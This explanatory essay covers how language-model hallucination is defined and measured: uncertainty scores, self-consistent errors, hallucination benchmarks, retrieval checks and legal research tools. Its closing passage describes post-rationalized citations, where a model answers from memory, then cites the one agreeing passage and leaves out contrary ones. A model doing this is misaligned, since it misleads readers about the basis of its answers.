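For comparison, Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 1.5% on a separate test of news summaries in December 2024. A model summarising an article can use its text, but summarising also differs in difficulty from recalling obscure facts, so the gap between 1.5% and 45.2% doesn't isolate the effect of having a source.

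None of the three tests checks answers against a model's actual training data. PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that developers included it. An answer that disagrees with Wikipedia counts as a hallucination even if the model learned it from another website. On short questions, this is much the same as an ordinary accuracy test that counts refusals separately, and Bang and colleagues found that the models ranked similarly on SimpleQA, which they class as a factuality test. NonExistentRefusal comes closer to the definition, because any model's training data almost certainly contain no information about a thing that doesn't exist.

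### Is training data a better reference than the truth?

The main argument for the new definition is that different errors need different remedies. Retrieval could supply the newer information needed by a model that still names Tokyo, but a model that describes a non-existent bookstore needs to detect that it has no information and abstain. Developers can't tell which problem they have from a test that counts both as factual errors.

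Truth can also be a difficult standard to maintain because facts change. Bang and colleagues examined TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. One of its reference answers is that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, which became inaccurate when Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out. A model's training data, by contrast, stay fixed once training ends.

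But developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so even researchers who test these models usually have to guess what the data contain, as Bang and colleagues do with Wikipedia.

Training data also contain contradictions. Bang and colleagues say that an answer isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Suppose a million pages say that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and one mistaken page says 1889. The rule doesn't require the answer to depend on the page that supports it, so "1889" isn't a hallucination even if the model retained nothing from that page and produced the date through an unlucky random draw.

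Some of the training data are false. Bang and colleagues accept that a model which repeats a popular misconception therefore isn't hallucinating, and so they argue that TruthfulQA tests factuality. This is coherent, but a model with a low hallucination rate in their sense can still give many false answers. A user who wants to avoid false answers also needs to know the factuality rate.

The word "consistent" causes a further problem. In imaging, a reconstruction is consistent unless the data rule it out. By that standard, any date a model invented for Tessaro's birthday would be consistent with the training texts, since none of them mentions it, and so wouldn't be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they count any description of Storyhouse as a hallucination. An answer must therefore have positive support in the training texts. But if a model correctly multiplies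 two numbers that no training text multiplies, no text states its answer. Answers that follow from the texts could also count as supported, but then someone would have to work out what follows from trillions of tokens.

Medical researchers have taken a similar approach to images that don't come from measuring a patient. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, define a hallucination in *Hallucinations in medical devices* as an error that is plausible to the user, whether or not it does harm. For a reconstructed scan, they compare the output with a reference image of the same patient. Some AI systems instead generate synthetic scans from random noise, for instance to train other software. These scans have no corresponding patient, so Granstedt and colleagues use the anatomy represented in the training data as the reference. By this standard, a synthetic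 image of a retina with several optic discs instead of one is a hallucination.

Closed-book answering resembles this case because nothing in the input determines the answer. However, a synthetic retina can't be wrong about a patient because it doesn't belong to one. A question about Tessaro's birthday concerns a particular person, so an answer could give the wrong date even if it agreed with every training text.

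## Can a model check its own answer without outside evidence?

Someone who asks a model for Maria Tessaro's birthday usually has neither the training texts nor the parish register to check the answer against. They can ask ten times and see whether the date changes, or ask the model how sure it is. If they run the model on their own computer, they can also read the probabilities and other internal numbers behind each answer. Researchers have turned all of these into scores for spotting errors, but the scores measure how consistent the model is with itself. Consistency often predicts the truth when the model has stored the fact, but it can badly mislead when the model keeps making the same mistake.

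### From token probabilities to hidden states

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. If it writes "14 March" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. One of the 46 scores that Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) compare in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* is the negative logarithm of this number:

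uncertainty = −ln p(token 1) − ln p(token 2) − …

A model's uncertainty about an answer can be measured by adding up the negative natural logs of the token probabilities. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each give a total of 0.21, while an answer with an overall probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Extra tokens can only add to the total, so long answers tend to look less certain than short ones, and some versions divide by the number of tokens to offset this. Wording also affects the result, because a model that puts most of its probability on one date may still split it between "14 March" and "March 14", which makes either version alone look doubtful.

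Another of the 46 scores compares the probability of the answer with and without the question. If removing the question makes no difference, the model would have written the same answer anyway. A large difference shows only that the model associates Tessaro's name with that date, and her actual birthday may have had no influence on that association. In Agnimo and colleagues' tests, this score was often among the weakest.

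A user can also ask the model for a confidence level, such as "80% sure". In a variant called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, software asks the model whether its own answer is correct and reads the probability it assigns to "True". Scoring rules with a confidence threshold need some estimate of this kind, though the estimate comes from the same weights as the answer.

Other methods compare repeated answers. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, checks an answer against further samples from the same model and needs only the text. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced the same year, first groups the samples by meaning, so that "14 March" and "March 14" count as one answer. If P(C) is the probability of a group C, then

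semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) · log₂ P(C)

It is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it grows as the answers scatter.

The last group of methods uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) applied the idea before the model had written anything. A model answered each Wikipedia question five times, and a question counted as known if all five answers were right and as unknown if all five were wrong. Simple probes needed only the early and middle layers to distinguish known from unknown questions accurately. *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024) looked for similar early signs of error across 15 kinds of writing task.

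Training a probe takes outside evidence, because someone has to check the answers it learns from. That evidence is about other questions, so it can show how often the probe has been right before, but not when Tessaro was born.

### Ten answers about one birthday

Suppose a model answers the question about Tessaro ten times. Two dates come up twice and six come up once, which makes eight different dates. If we use each date's share of the samples as its probability, the semantic entropy is

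2 × 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 6 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 = 0.93 + 1.99 = 2.92 bits

The maximum entropy for ten samples is 3.32 bits, when all the dates differ. The scatter is good evidence that the model doesn't have the date, and you can see it without consulting the register. The same check would have flagged DeepSeek-V3's three answers for Adam Kalai's birthday, which were all different dates.

Suppose that all ten answers are 14 March, but Tessaro was born on 9 October. The entropy is zero, as it would be if the question were about Albert Einstein and the model correctly answered 14 March ten times. The samples look the same in both cases. Drawing more of them doesn't help, because a model that puts 99% of its probability on a wrong date will repeat that date about 99 times in 100.

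Agreement among samples also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before software picks a token. Suppose a model gives one date 80% and another 20%, and treat each date as a single token. At a temperature of 1, all ten samples give the first date about 11% of the time. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to 94% and 6%, so all ten samples give the first date about 55% of the time, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

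Imaging software can also draw several reconstructions from one scan. For the detector that recorded a sum of 10, it might return (7, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 8). Each reconstruction has to fit the reading, so they differ only along the null direction. Their spread gives some idea of what the reading doesn't determine, and the sum they share was measured.

Image reconstructions can also share a mistake. If the prior is too narrow, all ten may be (5, 5) when the truth is (9, 1). Diffusion posterior sampling is particularly prone to this because it tends to search for the most probable image. However, if brightness can't be negative, the reading still limits the error to 5 units per pixel, whereas ten matching birthdays could be wrong by half a year.

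### Why does agreement predict the truth at all?

When many training texts give the same date for a person, training raises the probability the model assigns to that date. Without such texts, the probability is usually less concentrated on one date, so repeated answers tend to vary. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore a sign that something in training favoured that answer, and for well-documented facts, the favoured answer is usually true.

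How much ten matching answers are worth depends on the questions. Suppose a model gives the correct date ten times out of ten for 90% of the people whose birthdays it has stored. For people it knows nothing about, it gives the same wrong date ten times in 5% of cases. If half of all questions are about stored birthdays, the probability that ten matching answers are right is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

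If only one question in a hundred is about a stored birthday, the same calculation gives 0.15. The model's agreement with itself doesn't show which figure is more accurate for a particular user.

Hidden states have a similar weakness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors unsupported by any association in the weights from errors that rest on a strong but misleading one. Suppose texts about a painter born in Lyon nearly always mention Paris, so a model gives Paris as the birthplace. The paper found that such errors arise from internal processes much like those of correct recall. The hidden states mainly showed whether the model was recalling something, and were a much weaker sign of whether the answer was true. A probe might therefore catch an invented birthday for Tessaro but miss the painter's false birthplace.

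### How well do the scores find real errors?

Many earlier evaluations compared uncertainty scores with general measures of answer quality. Agnimo and colleagues compared these scores with hallucinations specifically, on four tests. Three came from HalluLens, including its closed-book PreciseWikiQA questions. The fourth, RAGTruth, contains summaries and other texts that models wrote from supplied documents. People marked the unsupported parts of these texts.

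On PreciseWikiQA, all six families of scores beat chance on average. The best families used token probabilities, either from one answer or from several samples. On RAGTruth, the families did little better than chance. One likely reason is that a model can have low uncertainty about a true statement that isn't in the document, which RAGTruth labels a hallucination. For Llama 2 13B, the number of tokens in a response predicted hallucinations on RAGTruth better than any uncertainty score. The model's shortest responses contained a hallucination 27% of the time, compared with 85% for its longest.

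The scores work best where there is no document to compare with, as in closed-book answering. But a score that did well on one test often did badly on another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged only 0.09 to 0.13 for the scores' rankings on different tests. The rankings agreed more between models on PreciseWikiQA, where τ was 0.66. All three models were old and small, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current ones.

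Scores that measured how unusual an answer's hidden states were compared with a reference set performed consistently poorly. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not look unusual, because the model generates it in the same way as any other.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors like the ten identical wrong dates. They had models answer science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. They tested how well several methods distinguished self-consistent errors from correct answers, and did the same for the other errors. The table gives the range of AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing, across four models and two sets of questions.

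| Method | Errors that varied | Errors that repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set as in training | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, different question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapses almost by definition, because an error that repeats every time has the lowest possible entropy and a correct answer can at best tie with it. The drop in the other rows is more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not select the errors by token probability or hidden states. Probes kept a useful part of their accuracy, so the hidden states contain some information that the samples don't.

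Larger models made fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of errors that repeated stayed level or rose slightly. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help detect errors that the first model keeps repeating. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model and trained another probe on that model's hidden states. Combining the two probes improved detection of repeated errors in every comparison, such as from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. When the much larger Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used only the larger model's hidden states.

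A second model can provide outside evidence in a limited way, if it has kept a fact that the first one lost. But both models learned largely from the same kind of web text, so both may repeat a mistake that is common there. If nobody ever published Tessaro's birthday, neither model will have learned it.

### How often do current models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual recall benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company's launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that all but three of the models tested at the time were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The current version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers each question once,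 according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained.

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). (Effort settings control how much a model reasons before it answers.) The table shows three other models, using figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October. The last two columns are approximations calculated from the hallucination rate and the net score, which is the percentage of correct answers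 minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65 | 17 |

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on about 17 questions in 100, or roughly one in five of those it tried to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 later led the benchmark with 79% correct and a net score of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100. So it guessed, rather than declining to answer, on more than half of the 21 it didn't get right.

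A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in the later standings, at 8%. The rate can also change with effort. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4% at medium effort, whereas it had scored 11% at high effort.

### What does abstention achieve?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it abstains on 40 of them at random, about 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones remain. There are fewer wrong answers, but each remaining answer is still only 60% likely to be right. If it abstains on exactly the 40 errors, all 60 remaining answers are right. Agnimo and colleagues use a measure that places each uncertainty score between these two extremes, from 0 for random abstention to 1 for perfect abstention, averaged over every possible number of abstentions. Abstention can therefore remove errors only as well as the uncertainty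 score distinguishes them from right answers, and an error that the model repeats with full confidence will usually remain.

SimpleQA Verified shows the trade-off on stored (parametric) knowledge alone, because Haas and colleagues give models no search or other tools. Its short questions ask for obscure facts, such as where David Hibbett earned his bachelor's degree, and fewer than 4% require reasoning. A model can't score by listing several candidate answers, because a response that doesn't settle on one counts as not attempted.

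Two models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, got almost the same overall score (28.3 and 28.2), which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. But per 100 questions, Claude Opus 4 gave 19 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 28 correct answers and 69 wrong ones. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Gemini 2.5 Flash because it gets more right. Someone who can't would probably prefer Claude Opus 4, since the nine additional correct answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash come with 53 additional wrong ones.

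Neither model gains any evidence by abstaining. Answering "I don't know" avoids giving the user a false birthday for Tessaro, but it doesn't rule out any of the 365 possible dates. On SimpleQA Verified, models that could use tools to look up answers got almost every question right.

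## Can a retrieved document serve as a measurement?

A model with a search tool can fetch a page about Maria Tessaro before it answers, and a reader can compare the answer with that page. This looks like the check on a reconstructed image, with the page in place of the scanner's recording. A recording is a useful check because it depends on the patient, physicists know the measurement operator, software can compute a residual for any candidate image, and engineers know how noisy the scanner is and what it can't detect. A retrieved page may have all four of these properties, some of them or none. (A model can also ignore a good page, but that is a different failure.)

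### Four pages about one birthday

Suppose that Tessaro was born on 9 October and that a search returns four pages:

| Page | Date on the page | Date on the page if she had been born on 14 March |
|---|---|---|
| A scan of the parish register | 9 October | 14 March |
| A sports site about a cyclist who is also called Maria Tessaro | 2 July | 2 July |
| A family-tree site whose owner mistyped the register entry | 19 October | Probably 14 March |
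| A biography that a language model wrote from memory | 3 May | 3 May |

The register and the family-tree site depend on the schoolteacher's birthday, and the other two pages don't. A page can depend on her birthday and still get it wrong, as the family-tree site does, but that site still carries information because a typing error usually leaves part of the date intact. The sports site may be accurate about the cyclist, but it carries no information about the schoolteacher. If the biography happened to give 9 October, it would be right only by luck, so it still wouldn't be evidence of her birthday.

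Bayes' rule shows how much each page is worth. Suppose typists copy register dates correctly 90% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other 364 dates. Starting from a flat prior, one typist's page gives its date a probability of 90%. If a second typist worked from the register separately and arrived at the same date, the probability becomes

0.9² / (0.9² + 364 × (0.1/364)²) = 0.99997

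because two people rarely make the same random mistake. But if the second site copied the first, its page would show the same date whatever the register said. It adds nothing, and the probability stays at 90%. Ten family-tree sites that agree on 19 October may all go back to one slip of the finger.

The weight a reader should give the sports site's page depends on whom it describes. A reader who sees a 50% chance that the cyclist and the schoolteacher are the same person should give 2 July a probability of about 50%, and one who knows they are different people should ignore the page. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes this rule in a fact-checking prompt, under which a passage about a different thing with the same name is irrelevant and neither supports nor refutes the claim.

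The biography doesn't change the probability of any birth date, which stays at 0.27%. A model's biography of Albert Einstein would contain information about his birthday, but if the same model later retrieved that biography, the text would add nothing to what its weights already contained.

### From the fact to the page

A historian can describe how an entry in a parish register came about. A parent reported the birth, a priest wrote down the date, and an archive digitized the book. This account is less exact than a physicist's simulation of a scan, but it is enough to predict what the entry would look like if the birthday were different.

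A web page that names no author and cites no sources is much harder to place in the table, because its wording doesn't show which row it belongs to.

Unlike a scanner, a search engine also selects which pages to return. If a model guesses 14 March and then searches for "Maria Tessaro born 14 March", it will tend to find pages that contain those words. The evidence then depends partly on the guess. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for evaluating AI-written research reports, reduces this risk by checking each claim with neutrally worded search queries and ignoring the report's own citations.

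### The nearest thing to a residual

Software can compare an answer with a page using an entailment check, in which a classifier predicts whether a passage supports a claim. The strictest meaning of support is logical. According to *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a document supports a sentence if the sentence follows from the document, even if the document never states it outright. For example, a register entry that gives Tessaro's birth date as 9 October supports the claim that Tessaro was not born in March.

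If the classifier returns a probability that the document supports the answer, one minus that probability works a little like a residual. With the register as the document, this value might be 0.02 for 9 October and 0.99 for 14 March. Anyone with the page and the answer can compute it without knowing the true birthday. The imaging residual is useful because it, too, can be computed without knowing the true image.

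Entailment is stricter than data consistency because the document must support the answer, not just be compatible with it. If a page describes Tessaro's school but doesn't mention her birthday, an entailment check should reject any date given as her birthday.

Checkers sometimes confuse the two standards. In a test in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of models compared claims with reference texts. The panel accepted all 300 unaltered claims, but also 42 of 300 claims with false additions. The references didn't contradict the additions because they didn't mention them.

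These mistakes are possible because the checker is a learned model. An imaging residual is the difference between two sets of numbers, computed with an operator that physicists derived independently of the reconstruction. An entailment checker has to interpret language using what it learned from other texts. On human-labelled claims from biographies, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time and MiniCheck, a small specialised checker, 83.1%.

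Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They first had to repair the test, because 6.7% of the examples had the wrong label and another 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, whether an article about the football club Manchester United supported the claim depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is the club's nickname. On the repaired test, the best checker without worked examples in its prompt scored 86 out of 100 on macro F1, which averages performance on supported and unsupported claims. The team looked for bad labels only where at least one strong model disagreed with the annotators, so mistakes that the models and the annotators shared would have remained.

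Long answers are harder to check because one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Cheng and colleagues compared the automatic judges for their supplied-document test with human ratings of 320 responses. The two judges they chose had macro F1 scores of about 65. Humans rated about 79% of the responses as grounded in the document, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them more often than either chosen judge did (76% and 72%). That judge would have caught no errors, so macro F1 is a better measure here than the rate of agreement.

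More evidence doesn't remove this kind of error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a fact-checking system retrieved the complete reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims when that evidence was easy to find. It still made 62 errors, 56 of them after retrieving all the evidence. But some apparent errors in such tests are faults in the answer key. Two annotators in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reviewed a sample of fact-checkers' errors, and both judged 38% to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases.

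### What the pages leave out

Engineers can work out before a scan which details a scanner will miss, because its null space follows from its operator, but nobody can work out in advance which facts a web search will miss. If a search finds no birthday for Tessaro, perhaps nobody published it, or perhaps the search engine missed the page. When the system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* had to search full document collections, 37 of its errors involved evidence that wasn't in the collection, and 28 involved evidence in the collection that it failed to retrieve. It made only 20 errors after retrieving all the reference evidence. A user who sees a single answer can't tell which of these cases applies.

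A reader can still ask whether the retrieved text is enough to settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if it makes some answer to the question plausible. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient because, like a second detector, it narrows the feasible answers to one.

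Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if it picks out an answer, even a wrong one, because a system answering a real question has no correct answer to compare it with. They used a model to rate sufficiency from the question and the text alone, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. In the Tessaro example, the mistyped page and the invented biography are as sufficient as the register.

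Insufficient text can also do harm. In MuSiQue, a standard set of multi-step questions, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the examples tested. A cautious model would abstain on many of these, but the models that Joren and colleagues tested abstained less often when given text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, whereas GPT-4o hardly changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may make a model more confident. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

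### Two questions about the same page

"What date does this page give?" and "When was Maria Tessaro born?" may have the same answer, but they call for different checks.

When someone asks what a page says, the page is the object in question. In the notation of imaging, x is the text and A leaves it unchanged, so y = x. With no null space and no noise, an answer that agrees with the text is correct. The same applies to summaries, translations and questions about a contract. In principle, the text is enough to check the answer completely, although software may do the check badly and some sentences are ambiguous.

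When someone asks about Tessaro, the question is about a birth that happened decades ago, and the page is testimony about it. Agreement with the page shows only that the answer repeats what somebody wrote. If the page's author was mistaken, an answer that matches it is false. Many attempts to ground answers in sources check whether the answer matches the page, then treat the result as showing whether the answer is true.

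A research report can cite every source accurately and still be wrong because the sources are out of date or unreliable, and checking it only against the cited pages won't reveal the error. Ben Avraham and colleagues call this the Citation-Alignment Fallacy. Evaluation by a model without search has a similar weakness. The researchers took 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, and generated one set of reports with information from December 2025 and another with information that stopped in January 2025. On an existing benchmark, both sets scored almost the same for comprehensiveness (50.02 and 50.04).

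Testimony can also lose its qualifications when one text restates another. Suppose a neighbour tells an AI assistant, "I think Maria was born in October", and the assistant stores the note "Maria was born in October". *FACTWASH* (2026) describes checks that compare such notes with the original conversation and flag a missing hedge or attribution. These checks can restore "the neighbour thinks", but they can't establish whether Maria was born in October.

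### Real cases, wrong law

Legal research is a demanding test of retrieval because most of the documents are genuine but many no longer apply. Companies have nevertheless advertised retrieval as a cure for invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools in spring 2024 on 202 questions they had written or collected and publicly registered beforehand. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim.

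Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on slightly more than one in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval helped, but far less than the advertising suggested. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, and the companies have since changed their products.

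The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could infer what probably went wrong. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. A hallucination can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool missed the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38 | 23 | 34 |
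| The model reasoned badly | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The first two causes concern the documents, and comparing the answer with the document could miss both. In a trial question outside the main results, Lexis+ AI explained when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws. The answer linked to a real case that no court had overturned. That case accurately described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* at the time, but the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. Magesh and colleagues point out that evaluations of retrieval often assume that every document is true and applicable, but that in law, some are not.

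Another question was about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Magesh and colleagues report that Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided. This is a weaker form of the namesake problem. The case involved a party called William Luther, and the search probably retrieved it because the names are similar.

A statute is an unusual document because its text is the law, not a report about it. A question about what one section requires is therefore close to a question about what the page says. But a lawyer usually wants to know which rule governs a dispute today, and that also depends on later amendments, court rulings and the facts of the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must therefore not only exist but also support the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the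 right date.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) suggests that the problem persists. It tested eight systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the body of law. The paper also reports a rate that counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never exceed the first, but for the best system on the civil code it was 16.6%, compared with 8.3%. The two rates can't come from the same set of judgments, so the exact percentages deserve caution.

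Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools that compare laws across all US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and the Lexis+ tool 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lawyers still trust such tools too readily. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

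### Sensors and live databases

Some tools give a model something much closer to a measurement. Suppose a user asks how warm a greenhouse is, and the model reads 21.4 °C from a thermometer there. The reading depends on the temperature, and the manufacturer specifies an error of at most 0.5 degrees. If the model answers 24 °C, the residual is 2.6 degrees, more than five times the specified maximum error. We also know the sensor's main limitation, which is that it measures the air around it and not the far end of the greenhouse.

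A live query to a civil registry falls between the thermometer and the web page. An identity number rules out namesakes, and the rule that turns a stored record into a reply is exact, so software can check the reply against the record. But the record, like the parish register, is connected to the birth only through somebody who reported a date and somebody else who entered it. The query therefore measures what the database contains, which is testimony about Tessaro.

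For a few facts, the database record makes the fact true rather than just reporting it. A bank balance is whatever the bank's ledger shows, apart from mistakes the bank would later have to correct, and a train seat is reserved because the booking system lists it as reserved. A query about such a fact reads it directly. The model may still query the wrong account or misread the reply, and Cheng and colleagues mention knowledge-base calls as a source of new factual errors that their tests don't cover.

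### Don't scientists trust their instruments too?

It would be unfair to demand more of documents than of scanners, because scientific measurement also rests on testimony, in the form of manuals, certificates and other people's tests. A radiologist reads an MRI image without first deriving the physics, and the hospital trusts the manufacturer's model of the scanner. If that model is wrong, the residual can be misleading, as it was when Bhadra and colleagues added phase noise to their simulated scans.

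Documents can undergo something like calibration. Engineers calibrate a scanner by scanning an object whose contents they know. Similarly, a historian could compare 200 entries in the parish register with hospital records. If four disagreed and the hospital records were right each time, the register's error rate would be about 2%. The historian could then apply Bayes' rule to an entry just as an engineer would to a reading from a noisy detector, so there is no sharp line between such a register and an instrument.

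The difference is how far the calibration carries over. A scanner that passed its test on Monday will almost certainly obey the same physics on Tuesday, whoever the patient is. The historian's 200 entries are good evidence about the next entry by the same priest, but they are no evidence about an anonymous web page. Checking that page's author would, in turn, provide little evidence about the author of the next one. A search engine can list sources of very different reliability together, and a model that retrieves five of them must estimate five operators, usually from one page each.

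Calibration also needs a trustworthy reference, and even official ones contain errors. Afane and colleagues scored the tools they tested against a survey of state laws that attorneys at the US Department of Labor compile over six months each year. Their own research tool, STARA, agreed with the survey on 83% of the questions. More than half of its apparent errors were errors in the survey, which the researchers could discover only by reading the statutes. The attorneys had missed many provisions, including self-employment programmes or similar laws in five states. After corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%, but the researchers corrected only STARA's results, so this figure isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

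## Does the answer depend on the retrieved text?

A retrieved page is more text in a language model's input, and no step in the process compares the finished answer with it. If a search returns the parish register, which gives Maria Tessaro's birthday as 9 October, the model may copy that date or write a different one that its weights make more likely. Diffusion posterior sampling, by contrast, moves the image toward the recorded data at every step, so the data affect the image even where they conflict with the prior.

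A register entry can therefore be very reliable evidence of the birthday and still have no influence on the answer. We can test for influence by changing the date on the page. If the model answers 9 October when the page gives 9 October, and 14 March when the page gives 14 March, its answer depends on the page.

### What happens when the page contradicts the model's memory?

When a retrieved text is accurate, it is often impossible to tell whether the model used it. Given a biography of Albert Einstein, a model will give his birthday as 14 March whether the date came from the biography or from its weights. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, argue that only a text that contradicts the model's memory can distinguish the two sources. They built 99,094 such examples with software that finds the name that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another name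 of the same type. In one altered passage, the actor David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois" instead of Chicago.

A model that answers "Amritsar" has followed the passage, but the answer "Chicago" is harder to interpret. The passage may have had no effect, or it may have had only a small one because Amritsar is in India, which makes the sentence absurd.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) measures how often small open models give the altered answer when a text contains altered facts. Without the text, Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer to 1.3% of single-fact questions, and Qwen3-8B to 1.4%. With the text, these figures rose to 49.0% and 64.2%. The text had a large effect but often failed to override the weights, although the exact-match scoring also counts some differently worded answers as failures. On questions that needed several steps and came with several altered facts, Llama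 3.1 8B gave the altered answer 22.5% of the time, and Qwen3-8B 50.2%.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Parameters vs. Context* that wrong or irrelevant retrieved text can make a model less accurate than it would be with the question alone. They train models to choose between memory and the text, using examples labelled by whether memory, the text or both support the correct answer. Making those labels requires the correct answer, which isn't available when someone asks the model a real question.

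### Where did the citation come from?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer from retrieved documents, often attach a citation to each claim. A reader can open the cited page to check whether it supports the claim, but cannot tell from this whether the page influenced the answer.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. This is stricter than the usual sense of faithfulness, which is agreement with a text. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says so. The citation is correct, but it isn't faithful if the model would have written the same sentence without the page. They use the term post-rationalization for cases like this, where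 the model answers from memory and cites a document that seems to fit.

If the model's answer is fixed before it reads the retrieved text, it can cite the one passage in five that agrees and omit the four that don't. The reader then sees a supporting source and doesn't know about the others. A page that supports a true claim is still useful, however the model came to cite it.

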